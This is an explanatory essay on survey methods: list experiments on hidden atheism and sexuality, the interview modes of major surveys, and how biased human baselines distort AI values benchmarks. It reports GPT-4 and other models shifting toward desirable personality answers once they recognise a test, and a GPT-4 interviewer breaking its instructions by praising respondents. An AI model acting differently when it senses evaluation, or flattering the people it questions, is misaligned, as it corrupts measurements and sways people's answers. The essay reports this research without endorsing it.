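In the best-known list experiment on religion, the psychologists Will Gervais and Maxine Najle estimated how many Americans don't believe in God. In their first sample of 2,000 people, respondents counted the statements that were not true of them, and one group's list included the extra statement "I believe in God". In the second sample, also of 2,000, they counted true statements, and the extra one was "I do not believe in God". Why Evolution Is True's *Are there more American atheists than we thought?* (2017) gives estimates of 32% (95% interval 11 to 54%) for the first sample, 20% (6 to 35%) for the second, and 26% (13 to 39%) for the two combined.

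When asked directly online, 17% said they did not believe, close to the 16% in Pew's main survey of 2023 and 2024. Both figures are higher than the 12% in Pew's phone survey. The evidence that people admit more disbelief on a form than by phone is therefore stronger than the evidence that they still hide some of it on the form. Najle said in a University of Kentucky announcement that one in three atheists in the online survey had not disclosed their disbelief. This follows from the central estimates (26% from the list and 17% from the direct question), but the interval for the list estimate reaches well below 17%, so the true share could be much smaller, or even zero.

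One of the study's own checks also failed. Some respondents in the second sample got the statement "I do not believe that 2 + 2 is less than 13", which should be true of nobody. The method estimated that it was true of 34%, a higher share than it estimated for atheism in the same sample. Gervais and Najle call this "our most damning result" in a passage quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *How many atheists are there in the U.S.?* (2019).

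Guessing alone is unlikely to explain the 34% estimate, which should have been zero. When a list has one more statement, people who pick a number at random pick a number that is 0.5 higher on average, so every 10% of the sample that guesses adds about five percentage points to the estimate. About two-thirds of the sample would have to guess to produce 34%. The awkward negative wording probably confused many people, and chance may have contributed. A second check went much better, with the list method estimating disbelief at almost exactly 100% among self-described atheists and 13% among everyone else.

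On sexuality, Coffman, Coffman and Ericson compared direct questions with lists in *The Size of the LGBT Population and the Magnitude of Antigay Sentiment*. All of the more than 2,500 participants answered anonymously on their own computers. Pew Research Center reported these results from the experiment:

| Answer | Direct question | List |
|---|---|---|
| Is not heterosexual | 11% | 19% |
| Has had a same-sex sexual experience | 17% | 27% |
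| Disapproves of having an openly gay manager | 16% | 27% |
| Thinks it should be legal to discriminate in hiring | 14% | 25% |
| Thinks gay people can change their orientation if they choose | 22% | 15% |

If these estimates are right, people hold things back even on an anonymous web form, so a self-administered baseline may also understate the number of gay people and the hostility towards them. In the last row, fewer people endorsed the conservative answer when the list hid their individual answers, which doesn't fit the idea that everyone simply wants to sound accepting. The method also passed a check with eight harmless statements, making no significant difference for seven of them. But the participants were volunteers from an online work platform, and were younger, more educated and more liberal than the country as a whole.

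Lax, Phillips and Stollwerk (2016), in *Are Survey Respondents Lying about Their Support for Same-Sex Marriage?*, found no evidence that social desirability affected the overall level of support reported in a large 2013 election survey. That survey ran online, so the result doesn't show what people would have told an interviewer. It does agree with Pew's bridge study, which found 67% support in both of its surveys. Opposing same-sex marriage was still a mainstream political position in 2013, so people may have felt freer to say they opposed it than to say they objected to a gay manager.

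### Results across 264 experiments

Blair and colleagues collected published and unpublished list experiments up to the end of 2017 and analysed 264 in which researchers expected people to over-report or under-report something. The table shows the share who gave an answer when asked directly minus the share estimated from the list experiment, in percentage points. A negative number means fewer people gave that answer when asked directly.

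| Topic and expected distortion | Experiments | Average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious prejudice, under-reported | 12 | −1 | −7 to 4 |
| Prejudice about sexual orientation, under-reported | 16 | −1 | −8 to 6 |
| Racial prejudice, under-reported | 9 | 4 | −2 to 9 |
| Vote buying, under-reported | 19 | −8 | −13 to −4 |
| Voter turnout, over-reported | 10 | 7 | −1 to 14 |
| Support for authoritarian regimes, over-reported | 21 | 14 | 7 to 21 |

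Blair and colleagues expected people to hide prejudice, but found that average under-reporting was near zero. Moderate bias is still possible, since the intervals include under-reporting of seven or eight points. Individual topics can also differ a lot from the average, so there could still be gaps like the 11 points that Coffman and colleagues found. Blair and colleagues found the clearest distortion where honest answers can be dangerous, which matters for survey baselines from authoritarian countries.

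An average near zero could also hide two opposite distortions. If half the population overstates its tolerance by 10 points and the other half understates it by 10, the direct question and the list will give the same estimate. Some list experiments have found hints of such patterns, but their samples were too small to confirm them.

The meta-analysis can't show which survey mode is more accurate either. Blair and colleagues recorded each study's mode, but certain topics were nearly always studied in certain modes, so they couldn't separate the effect of mode from that of topic. Many of the experiments were also too small to be useful. In 98 of the 264, the direct question would probably have come closer to the truth than the list.

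### Problems with the lists themselves

The choice of innocuous statements can change the result. *Are self-reported fertility preferences biased?* describes a 2022 survey that asked roughly 3,350 cohabiting women in five Nigerian states whether they wanted to avoid getting pregnant. When asked directly, 65% said yes, but the estimate was 49% using one list and 57% using another. The sensitive statement was the same in both lists, so the eight-point difference comes from the other statements or from chance. Both estimates suggest that the direct figure is too high, by 16 points with the first list and 8 with the second.

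A badly chosen list can also expose people. In the Kenyan survey, 20 people answered "five", which revealed to the interviewer what the list was meant to hide. Others in their position may have said "four" to avoid this, a ceiling effect that would make the estimate too low. A floor effect arises when the extra statement is something people want to claim, such as "I believe in God", because answering "zero" reveals that they don't believe. Researchers reduce both risks by mixing common and rare statements, so that few people agree with all or none of them.

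List experiments also don't help with self-deception, because people who believe their own flattering account will count it as true. Bursztyn and colleagues warn that some methods of reducing social desirability bias can backfire by confusing respondents or making a question seem more sensitive. Failed list experiments may also go unpublished, which would make the method look more reliable than it is.

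Blair and colleagues suggest that separating people from the interviewer while they answer may work better, because it adds no noise. Researchers have done this with secret ballots, screens and recorded questions played through headphones. The Nigerian survey used a similar method with another group of women, hiding each answer from the interviewer but not from the researchers. Of these women, 63% said they wanted to avoid pregnancy, compared with 64% when they answered directly. Either the interviewer had little influence on answers to this question, or the women were worried about who would see the data later.

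List experiments on religious belief are especially scarce in countries where admitting disbelief is risky. The John Templeton Foundation describes a project in which Gervais and the psychologist Azim Shariff planned to run list experiments in Saudi Arabia and Morocco, asking about belief in God, Sharia law and punishments for adultery. They first had to find enough participants and test whether "I do not believe in God" and "I disbelieve in God" produce the same estimate.

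## How the human data behind AI benchmarks were collected

AI benchmarks take their human baselines from direct questions, not list experiments, so the answers can depend on whether an interviewer asked the questions. Survey organisations publish whether an interviewer was used, but often in a separate document from the answers.

### The World Values Survey

Many cross-country tests of AI values use wave 7 of the World Values Survey, which covered 66 countries and territories. The *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* documentation, from the German social science archive GESIS, gives the survey mode for each. In 56 of them, interviewers questioned everyone face to face. The table shows the other ten.

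| Survey mode | Countries and territories |
|---|---|
| Post | Australia, Japan, New Zealand |
| Web | Canada, Netherlands |
| Web and phone | United States |
| Web and face to face | Hong Kong, Malaysia |
| Face to face, web, post and video interview | Great Britain, Northern Ireland |

The survey's own descriptions don't fully match this list. *World Values Survey Wave 7 (2017-2022) Cross-National Data-Set*, by Haerpfer, Inglehart and colleagues, lists only eight exceptions to face-to-face interviewing. It leaves out Japan and New Zealand, and says that Australians answered on the web as well as by post. The World Values Survey's file for comparing waves lists only five: the United States, Australia, Japan, Hong Kong and Malaysia. Anyone relying on that file alone would probably assume that Canadian and Dutch respondents had talked to an interviewer.

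Survey dates also vary, from January 2017, when fieldwork began in Bolivia, to July 2023, when it ended in India. The British survey took place five years after the American one. A difference between two countries can therefore partly reflect several years of change in opinion. The mode may also differ between surveys of the same country. British respondents answered the European Values Study face to face in 2018, but the World Values Survey in a mixture of modes in 2022.

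Some AI studies compare countries whose surveys used different modes. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) tests OpinionGPT, a language model with modules meant to represent particular groups, against German and American answers from wave 7. It treats those answers as the ground truth, but the Germans talked to an interviewer in person, while the Americans answered on the web or by phone.

*Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* applied its reworded prompts to ten questions from the same wave in the Netherlands (web), Germany (face to face) and Great Britain (mixed). On two questions, about strong leaders and about the environment versus the economy, the simulated answers moved closer to the human ones in all three countries. These baselines are awkward for a study of social desirability bias because the Dutch answers probably contain less of that bias than the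 German ones.

### Pew's American and global surveys

OpinionQA uses Pew's American Trends Panel, whose roughly 10,000 members mostly answer alone on the web. For eight years, Pew gave people without internet access a tablet and an internet plan. In Gramlich's *Q&A* (2024), the panel's manager, Dorene Asare-Marfo, says that this offer brought in fewer offline Americans than Pew had hoped, so in 2024 Pew began offering phone interviews instead. OpinionQA predates the change, but newer baselines from the panel will include some answers given to interviewers, mainly by people who can't or won't use the web.

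Pew's global surveys, which supply most of GlobalOpinionQA, use different modes in different countries. Pew Research Center's *Country-Specific Methodology* (2025) shows that in spring 2025 interviewers phoned people in Canada, Japan, South Korea and ten European countries. They interviewed people in person in India, Indonesia, Israel, Turkey, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil. In the United States and Australia, Pew used panels, and 99% of the Australian respondents answered online.

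Pew Research Center doesn't treat phone and face-to-face interviews as interchangeable. In 2024 it ran both kinds of survey in Hungary and Poland and used the face-to-face results in that year's reports. In 2025 it surveyed both countries by phone, so it compared those results with the 2024 phone results (*U.S. Image Declines in Many Nations Amid Low Confidence in Trump*). Pew has therefore published two sets of 2024 figures for each country, and a benchmark builder has to know which set is in the data. Pew still used a mix of phone, face-to-face and online interviews for its global survey in spring 2026.

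### National and European surveys

The General Social Survey interviewed people mainly at home until 2018, moved to the web in 2021 and has combined modes since 2022. Since 1988, respondents have filled in a section on sexual history and drug use themselves, so even in home interviews they didn't say every answer aloud.

The 2024 data also come in two versions. The single-year file has 3,986 respondents, including 677 Black, Hispanic, Asian American and Pacific Islander members of an online panel whom NORC left out of the file covering all years. A baseline from the single-year file therefore probably contains more web answers, especially from those groups. NORC advises against analysing one mode alone, because it designed the sample as a whole.

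The American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of voters, also combines modes. The *2024 Time Series Study* surveyed 5,521 people before the election, 77% of them on the web, 17% face to face, 4% on paper and 1% by phone. After the election, interviewers spoke again to 925 people from the in-person sample, 354 of them face to face, 344 by video and 227 by phone. A model that simulates the same voter before and after the election may therefore have to match answers from two modes. Researchers can easily check this because ANES (2025) records the mode of each interview and provides separate weights for the face-to-face and web samples.

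The European Social Survey used only face-to-face interviews in its first nine rounds, from 2002 to 2018, to prevent mode effects. During the pandemic, nine countries switched to self-completion while 22 kept interviewing face to face, according to the European Social Survey's *Modes of Data Collection*. Schanze, Hahn and colleagues describe Germany's switch in *Switching a Face-to-Face Survey to Self-Completion in Germany*.

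*Are Large Language Models Chameleons?* (2024) compares models with the 59,686 respondents in that round of the European Social Survey, including 8,725 from Germany, the most from any country. It acknowledges that survey results can deviate from the truth, but treats them as the "ground truth" by assuming they are representative. Even in a perfectly representative sample, people can give an interviewer different answers from those they would write on a form. The survey's data file shows whether each person answered in person, by video, on the web or on paper, so researchers can at least compare these groups.

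The next round, in 2023 and 2024, returned to face-to-face interviews, and the European Social Survey published Czechia's self-completed answers separately. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) uses this round to compare models with 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. Differences in mode can therefore explain little of the variation it finds between countries, but interviewers may still affect answers more in some countries than in others.

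The European Social Survey is moving from face-to-face interviews to self-completion. *Delivering the European Social Survey's mixed-mode round* (Hanson, Fitzgerald and Reece, 2026) describes the current round as a bridge. In 28 of the 31 countries expected to take part, half of the sample talks to an interviewer and half answers on the web or on paper. The organisers planned to release the data in November 2026 and April 2027. From the 2027-28 round, all countries will use self-completion, although interviewers may help people who couldn't otherwise take part, such as those who can't read.

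The table brings the surveys together with AI studies that use them. Some of those studies draw on earlier years of the same survey.

| Survey | Years | Mode | AI studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey, wave 7 | 2017-23 | Face to face in 56 of 66 countries and territories | Durmus and colleagues; Liu and colleagues; Wedgwood and colleagues; *Beyond Marginal Distributions* |
| American Trends Panel | 2014 onwards | Web, with a phone option since 2024 | Santurkar and colleagues; *AlignSurvey* |
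| Pew global surveys | 2025 | Phone, face to face or panel, depending on the country | Durmus and colleagues (earlier surveys) |
| General Social Survey | 1972-2018 | Mainly face to face | *AlignSurvey* (year not specified in its main data description) |
| General Social Survey | 2021 | Web, some phone | |
| General Social Survey | 2022 and 2024 | Face to face, web and phone | |
| ANES | 2024 | 81% web or paper, 19% face to face or phone | *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (ANES data) |
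| European Social Survey, round 10 | 2020-22 | Face to face in 22 countries, self-completion in nine | *Are Large Language Models Chameleons?* |
| European Social Survey, round 11 | 2023-24 | Face to face | *People Are Not Just Their Countries*; *AlignSurvey* |

A German baseline could come from face-to-face interviews (World Values Survey), phone interviews (Pew's 2025 survey) or forms that people completed alone (round 10 of the European Social Survey).

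### When survey mode follows the country

Of the ten places in wave 7 that didn't rely wholly on face-to-face interviews, all but Malaysia are rich. They include the United States, Canada, Great Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Every country in Africa, Latin America and the Middle East used face-to-face interviews. Some rich countries did too, including Germany, Singapore and South Korea. Pew's global surveys show a similar divide between richer and poorer countries.

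Suppose that in each of two countries, 49% of people would say on a web form that they seldom attend religious services. If the first country's survey uses a web form and the second's uses interviewers, to whom only 40% admit it, the countries will appear nine points apart. A model that matches the first country will then seem to misrepresent the culture of the second. Controlling for mode can't solve this when each country uses only one, because researchers can't tell a mode effect from a national difference in the data.

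Durmus and colleagues found that their model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Libovický describes a test by Qu and Wang in which ChatGPT simulated World Values Survey answers better for Western, English-speaking countries. These are largely the countries where many or all respondents in wave 7 of that survey answered without an interviewer.

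A mode gap could therefore explain part of the models' apparent Western bias, though probably not most of it. A more direct explanation is that Durmus and colleagues' model learned mainly from English text and from feedback by North Americans. Their survey data also come mostly from Pew, which uses a different mix of modes.

Real differences between countries can also be much larger than any plausible mode effect. In GlobalOpinionQA, 83% of Russians chose a strong economy over a good democracy, compared with 41% of Americans, and no mode effect described so far comes close to that 42-point gap. But the figure for Turkey was 49%, only eight points above the American one, and a mode effect could easily produce a gap of that size on a sensitive question. Comparisons between countries with fairly similar results are therefore the most vulnerable.

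The same problem affects tests of whether a prompt makes a model more culturally accurate. Ten of the 13 country samples that Wedgwood and colleagues used came entirely from face-to-face interviews; the exceptions were the United States, Canada and Great Britain. Asking models to predict a typical person's answer helped most in places such as Jordan, Egypt, India and Kenya, and religiosity was one of the topics with the largest gains. The test can't show whether people there overstated or understated their religiosity to interviewers. If they overstated it, a model that exaggerates their devotion would get some credit, and if they understated it, an accurate prediction would look too religious.

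Mode effects also differ between countries. In *You Get How You Ask For*, Verdoes analysed answers from more than 15,000 respondents in 13 countries in the current round of the European Social Survey, which randomly assigned people to an interviewer or to self-completion. Across 96 questions on 20 themes, answers differed significantly between the two modes on average, and the themes most affected varied by country.

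This evidence is much broader than that from the American experiments, although the published abstract doesn't give the size or direction of the gaps. Hanson and colleagues report early signs that self-completion surveys over-represent educated people more than face-to-face interviews do in many countries, so some of the differences that Verdoes found may be selection effects.

### What the benchmark papers report about mode

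The main text of the GlobalOpinionQA paper doesn't mention survey mode. In footnotes, Durmus and colleagues accept that they inherit the "assumptions, and caveats" of survey research, and warn that measurement artefacts may contain biases. Their sample questions include "Don't know" as an answer, so a model could score lower if it doesn't match how often people avoided answering an interviewer.

Wedgwood and colleagues leave such answers out and rescale the rest. Their methods section covers question selection, language, weighting and scoring, but not survey mode. Liu and colleagues justify using the World Values Survey by citing its range of countries, its translations and its consistency over time. They also say that having more than 1,000 completed questionnaires per country ensures "to some extent" that the data reflect real human behaviour, but a large sample doesn't rule out a distortion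 that all the respondents share.

*AlignSurvey* is more explicit about the data its researchers collected themselves. It reports that 1,679 people filled in questionnaires on an online platform and that 15 social scientists conducted 161 interviews on the same themes. Its data section doesn't give the mode of the four existing surveys that supply another 411,174 training records. Those records include web answers from the American Trends Panel and face-to-face answers from the European Social Survey. The researchers shuffled the answer options so that models wouldn't learn to favour a particular position in the list. Shuffling can't remove an interviewer's influence on the answers, so a model could learn a mode difference as if it were a difference between Americans and Europeans.

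### Values data collected for AI

AI developers and researchers also gather people's values directly, usually on the web. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants completed a questionnaire about themselves and their preferences, then chatted by text with 21 language models and rated the replies. Some conversations were about values or controversial subjects.

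For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans which rules a chatbot should follow. Participants used a website to vote on one another's suggested rules and could add their own. Anthropic used the results to write principles for training a model. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank chatbot answers and compared their preferences with the company's rules for its models.

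None of these projects used human interviewers, so their data should contain less impression management than data from face-to-face surveys. In the Anthropic project, though, participants could read each other's suggestions, which made writing one more public than ticking a box on a form. PRISM's participants talked to the chatbots they were rating, and a chatbot's polite reply may influence what someone writes next.

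Recruitment also affects the data. Asare-Marfo, in her interview with Gramlich, warns that panels open to volunteers may attract some people who only want the payment and give careless or insincere answers. Better privacy can therefore come with a worse sample. PRISM included samples that matched the British and American populations on some traits, but its participants in other countries were existing users of an English-language website for paid studies.

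Developers also learn about values from paid raters, who compare a model's answers during training. Durmus and colleagues say the raters for their model were mainly North Americans whose demographics roughly matched the US census. Raters normally work alone at a screen, but a client sets their instructions and may check their results. Raters who want more work have a reason to choose the answer the client seems to prefer, even if they would give a different one to a friend or a survey interviewer.

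Privacy can also fail after a survey ends. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) trains models on World Values Survey answers and points out that earlier work of this kind did not discuss how to protect such sensitive information. Differential privacy adds carefully chosen noise to a computation so that the result reveals little about any one person. This limits what others can learn about respondents from a trained model, but it can't recover what respondents chose not to tell an interviewer.

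### AI as the interviewer

Language models can now ask the questions too. In a typical voice system, speech recognition turns the respondent's words into text, a language model decides what to say next, and a synthetic voice says it. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a field test in which such a system conducted a 123-question survey in about half an hour per person. Three of the four researchers work at the company VKL Research, and one of them led the field test, so they may have an interest in judging such systems favourably.

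It is hard to say whether an AI interviewer is more like a human interviewer or a form. Respondents answer aloud, as they would by phone, but no human has to hear the answer at the time. Research on older automated surveys suggests that people are often more candid about sensitive subjects with a machine than with a human interviewer. However, those systems mostly played recorded questions and had people press keys. In studies that Tirumala and colleagues cite, respondents to automated calls also gave extremely positive answers, skipped questions and misreported more often than respondents in other modes.

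The evidence on more conversational systems is mixed. In one experiment with text chatbots, people disclosed more about themselves to a chatbot with a more human style, but social desirability bias also rose slightly. Another study suggests that some people are more forthcoming by voice than on a web form. These results suggest that making the machine seem more human can bring back some of the social pressure that automation was supposed to remove, but they don't establish that an AI voice interviewer gets franker answers than a form.

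Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues (2024), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, compared AI and human interviewers directly, but their results provide little evidence about candour. They randomly assigned university students to discuss politics with either a human or GPT-4, and collected six human-led interviews and five AI-led ones. Answers to the AI were longer on average (52 words, compared with 33) and of similar quality. A fellow student watched each AI interview for technical problems, so the respondents weren't alone with the machine. The questions were also about topics such as the meaning of democracy, which few students would have much reason to lie about.

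The AI sometimes broke its instructions by praising an answer, for instance by calling a student's definition of politics "quite insightful". Respondents can infer from such praise what the interviewer approves of, and on a moral question this could influence their later answers. Tirumala and colleagues think that changing the synthetic voice's accent or apparent identity could have effects similar to changing a human interviewer, but at the time of their review nobody had tested this in a survey.

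## How an error in the human baseline changes an alignment score

In a benchmark, human answers count as correct whether a person or a machine asked the questions. If those answers lean towards the socially approved option, every comparison with a model shifts too, although some conclusions still hold.

Suppose a share h of people would give the approved answer if nobody were watching, and the survey overstates that share by b. The human baseline is then h + b. Let q be the share of the model's answers that go to the approved option. The signed desirability gap is how much more weight the model puts on that option than the human baseline does:

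q − (h + b) = (q − h) − b

The measured gap is therefore the true gap minus b. If h = 0.52 and b = 0.06, the survey baseline is 0.58. A model at 0.60 is eight points above the answers people give when unobserved, but a researcher measures a gap of only two points. A model at 0.56 is four points above those answers but two points below the baseline, so it seems to favour the approved answer less than people do.

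The error b can also be negative. In a conservative community, respondents may give the stricter answer because they expect the interviewer to prefer it, even though researchers often label the more tolerant answer as the approved one. The measured gap then overstates how much more tolerant the model is than the respondents.

### Signed gaps and distances

When a researcher subtracts one model's measured gap from another's, b disappears:

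(q₁ − h − b) − (q₂ − h − b) = q₁ − q₂

The difference between two models, or between two versions of one model, is therefore reliable even if the baseline is wrong, provided that both answer the same questions and are compared with the same human data. A wrong baseline can still distort a comparison of one model's gap in two countries, because b may differ between the countries.

Distances are more fragile because they ignore direction. The table shows two invented models answering a question with two options.

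| | Web baseline: 0.52 | Interview baseline: 0.58 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A: 0.50 | gap −0.02, distance 0.02 | gap −0.08, distance 0.08 |
| Model B: 0.60 | gap +0.08, distance 0.08 | gap +0.02, distance 0.02 |
| B's gap minus A's gap | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With two options, the Wasserstein score is one minus the distance. Against the web baseline, Model A scores 0.98 and the other model scores 0.92. Against the interview baseline, these scores are reversed, even though neither model has changed. The Jensen-Shannon scores, about 0.98 and 0.93, reverse in the same way.

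The two models switch order only when the point halfway between them, here 0.55, lies between the two baselines. Models at 0.70 and 0.80 would keep their order, but the interview baseline would make both look six points closer to people.

Some studies average squared differences instead, as Libovický does. For models A and B, the difference between their squared errors is

(q_A − h − b)² − (q_B − h − b)² = (q_A − h)² − (q_B − h)² + 2b(q_B − q_A)

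The last term is the effect of the baseline error. If the baseline is inflated (b is positive) and B gives the approved answer more often than A, the term is positive and counts against A, whatever people really think. In the example, it is 2 × 0.06 × 0.10 = 0.012, which turns A's lead of 0.006 into a deficit of 0.006.

Averaging over many questions reduces the effect of baseline errors that occur in only some of them. On a two-option question, changing the baseline by b can change one model's lead over another by at most 2b. If 20 of 144 questions each have an error of 0.06, the lead in the average score can move by up to 20 × 0.12 / 144, or about 0.017. Reaching that limit is unlikely because all 20 errors would have to shift the lead by the full 0.12 in the same direction. A score on religion or sexual morality alone could consist mostly of affected questions, in which case averaging would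 do little to reduce the effect.

### Dropping the people who gave no answer

Dropping non-answers can also shift a baseline, as it did with Pew's figures on homosexuality. Suppose the same population answers such a question on a form and in an interview, with these invented results:

| | Accept | Discourage | No answer | "Accept" after dropping non-answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | 60% | 35% | 5% | 63% (60 / 95) |
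| Interview | 60% | 28% | 12% | 68% (60 / 88) |

Equal shares of respondents said "accept", but one baseline is 63% and the other is 68%. A model at 65% is therefore two points too accepting compared with the first baseline and three points not accepting enough compared with the second.

Dropping non-answers amounts to assuming that people who didn't answer would have split like those who did. In the interview row, that assigns about eight of the 12 missing points to "accept". If seven of the missing points belong to people who would have ticked "discourage" on a form, the assumption is badly wrong for the people who withheld their answers because of the interviewer.

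Researchers commonly drop respondents who give no usable answer. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* drops them from its 2020 ANES data, where about 13% of respondents gave no usable answer on eight of the ten questions. If 60% of those who did answer chose the approved option, the share among all respondents could be anywhere from 52% to 65%, depending on what the missing people think.

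The actual error is probably much smaller. The missing rate is nearly the same for gun regulation, climate change and refugees, which suggests that many of these people missed a whole block of questions rather than refusing a sensitive one. The rate also varied little between demographic groups. When the researchers put non-response back as an extra category, the model did relatively well on much the same questions and groups, with a rank correlation of 0.90. This supports the pattern within one model's results, but it doesn't show whether two models would keep their order or whether the people who did answer were candid.

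### Measuring desirability bias in the models themselves

Language models also tend to give socially approved answers, and most attempts to measure this tendency use human survey answers as the baseline. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) instead compares each model with itself. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues gave models a 100-item personality questionnaire in batches of different sizes, starting a new conversation for each batch.

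GPT-4's scores were closer to the desirable end of each trait when it was given 20 questions at once than when it was given one at a time. For example, it scored higher on conscientiousness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism. The average change was 0.82 points on a five-point scale, or 1.20 human standard deviations. Five questions were enough for GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 to identify the questionnaire as a personality test more than 90% of the time. Telling a model that it was taking a personality test had a similar effect to giving it five questions.

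An error in people's average answers can't affect this result, because the human data supply only the unit of measurement. But the experiment measures how much a model's answers change with context, not how far they are from people's answers. The models it tested are also several generations old now.

*Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* directly measures how far models' answers are from people's. It gave three models 5,441 invented profiles based on the make-up of the American National Election Studies (ANES) sample and asked each profile about ten political and social topics. Five annotators marked the socially desirable answer to each question. They initially agreed on seven of the ten questions, and after discussion settled on a socially desirable answer for nine.

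All three models favoured those answers more than the ANES respondents did. The average signed gap was 0.117 for Llama-3.1-70B, 0.187 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.224 for Llama-3.1-8B. A gap of −0.169 on same-sex marriage lowered Llama-3.1-70B's average, partly offsetting its large positive gaps on racial diversity and drug addiction.

To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers drew new samples from both the human and the simulated answers 10,000 times. This accounts for chance differences in who was surveyed. It can't account for b, because every new sample of human answers comes from the same respondents and contains the same distortion. The true gap could therefore be 0.25 even if the interval around the measured gap of 0.187 is narrow.

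An error in the human baseline is most likely to change the sign of a gap that is close to zero. The study counts a change in wording as reducing desirability bias only if the gap was positive before the change, so it excludes GPT-4.1-mini's gaps of −0.048 on gender roles in 2020 and −0.034 on gun regulation in 2024. If people had overstated the approved answer by five points, the true gaps would both have been positive. No plausible baseline error would reverse the sign of the larger gaps, such as GPT-4.1-mini's gap of 0.429 on racial diversity.

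Politics is a more serious complication because the approved answer was also the more left-wing one on all nine questions. On seven of them, liberals were 44 to 60 points closer to it than conservatives. A model that simply leans left would get a positive gap on all nine. On the two questions that divide liberals and conservatives least, GPT-4.1-mini had mixed results, with a gap of 0.301 on drug addiction and the slightly negative gap on gender roles. The average gap probably reflects both a trained tendency to give socially approved answers and a political lean, and the data can't separate them.

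Methods that make people more candid did not reliably work on these models. Survey researchers often promise respondents that nobody will judge them. Adding such a promise and a request for sincerity increased GPT-4.1-mini's average absolute gap by 0.065. Asking in the third person what the respondent would think reduced GPT-4.1-mini's gap by 0.050 and Llama-3.1-8B's by 0.065 when combined with some neutral rewording, but increased Llama-3.1-70B's by 0.043. Each comparison uses the same human data before and after the prompt change, so an error in the baseline would matter here only where it changed the sign of a gap.

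*Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 406 questions from ANES, the GSS, the World Values Survey and an international study of decision-making. It reports on 18 models, although its main results table lists 23. Each model answered the questions using the demographic profiles of real respondents. The researchers ordered the options on each question from least to most benevolent and calculated how much more benevolent the model's answers were than the human ones.

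The average shift on questions about social desirability was 0.059, and every model's was positive. The average was 0.066 for harm aversion and 0.001 for questions the researchers classed as emotional softening, which they read as no clear shift. They define the human score as zero in every category, so a bias in the human answers could hide a real shift in emotional softening or make the other shifts look smaller than they are.

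Several of the study's findings don't depend on that zero, because they compare measured gaps with each other and b cancels. Within the Qwen2.5 family, instruction tuning raised the average shift at four of the five model sizes tested. Across three models, shifts were largest when the models answered as themselves, smaller when they played a person, and smallest when they predicted that person's choice.

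Another finding becomes stronger if people overstate their benevolence in surveys. The researchers rewrote the profiles to describe selfish people who tolerate harm, and asked three models to play them. On social desirability, prosociality and harm aversion, the models' answers never fell below the human average. If the true average is lower than the one measured, the models were even further from playing someone less benevolent than average.

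### Calibrating a model to a human zero

Li and colleagues also propose a correction that requires no retraining. They ask the model each question twice, once with a respondent's profile and once with only a neutral instruction to be a survey respondent. They then divide the first set of probabilities by the second, raised to a power α, and rescale the result:

P*(answer) ∝ P(answer | profile) / P(answer | neutral)^α

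With α = 0, nothing changes. A higher α removes more of the model's default preference. At an α of about 0.5, the shift in all six categories was close to the human zero, and at 1 the shift in some categories fell below it.

Suppose a model gives the approved answer with probability 0.70 when it has a profile and 0.80 when it doesn't. With α = 0.5, the two corrected weights are 0.70 / √0.80 = 0.783 and 0.30 / √0.20 = 0.671, so the approved answer gets 0.783 / (0.783 + 0.671), or 54%. If interviews put the human share at 54%, the correction looks perfect. If only 48% of people would give that answer on a form, the corrected model is still six points too high, and α would have to be about 0.67 to bring it down to 48%.

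The method can pull a model towards any human baseline, but it cannot detect errors in that baseline. The value of α that works best on interview data may be too weak for answers people gave without an interviewer. The best value could also vary by topic, since knowing the mode effect for questions about churchgoing doesn't help much in estimating it for questions about taxes.

### Formats that make people franker

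Another option is to change the format for people and models, in the hope that both will answer more candidly. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, people and models rated the same short descriptions. About 500 people took part in each experiment, answering online. One experiment asked people and models to rate, on a five-point scale, how likely they would be as a landlord to invite an applicant to view a home.

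People rated trans women 0.21 points lower than otherwise identical men, and trans men 0.20 points lower. The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B rated both groups 0.05 points higher than men. The version without instruction tuning rated them 0.18 and 0.21 points lower, close to the human result. Other pairs of models showed this pattern less clearly, and one Mistral model without instruction tuning also favoured trans applicants.

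Most models still picked stereotyped answers on a separate test when a question didn't contain enough information to answer it, and their free text was more toxic about some minority groups, so these results alone don't show that tuned models are free of prejudice against trans people. The researchers suspect that words such as "trans" trigger polite responses learned in training, but this remains a hypothesis because they did not examine the training data or the models' internal workings. The claim that descriptions make people franker comes from earlier research, and they did not test it on their own respondents.

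If both parts of the explanation are right, a better format reduces b and leaves most of the model's excess in place. The measured gap would then grow even though the model was no more biased than before. A benchmark builder who switched formats and saw scores fall could easily conclude that the models had become worse, when in fact the human data had improved.

A self-administered survey can have the same problem. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, compared 37 models with 263 Lithuanian employees who had filled in an anonymous online questionnaire about their work. No interviewer was present to influence the answers, but the employees were rating their own job performance, among other things. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė acknowledge that people overrate themselves on such questions, that this biases their baseline, and that they can't tell how much of a gap between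 model and human answers comes from the model and how much from the human answers.

In the study's data, the models' average answer was 0.49 points lower on the response scale than the employees'. Part of this difference could come from employees rating themselves generously, and part from the models' tendency to choose the middle of the scale, which the study documents separately. The models, unlike the employees, were also instructed not to give socially desirable answers. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that the models were too modest or too negative.

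### How these sizes compare with mode effects

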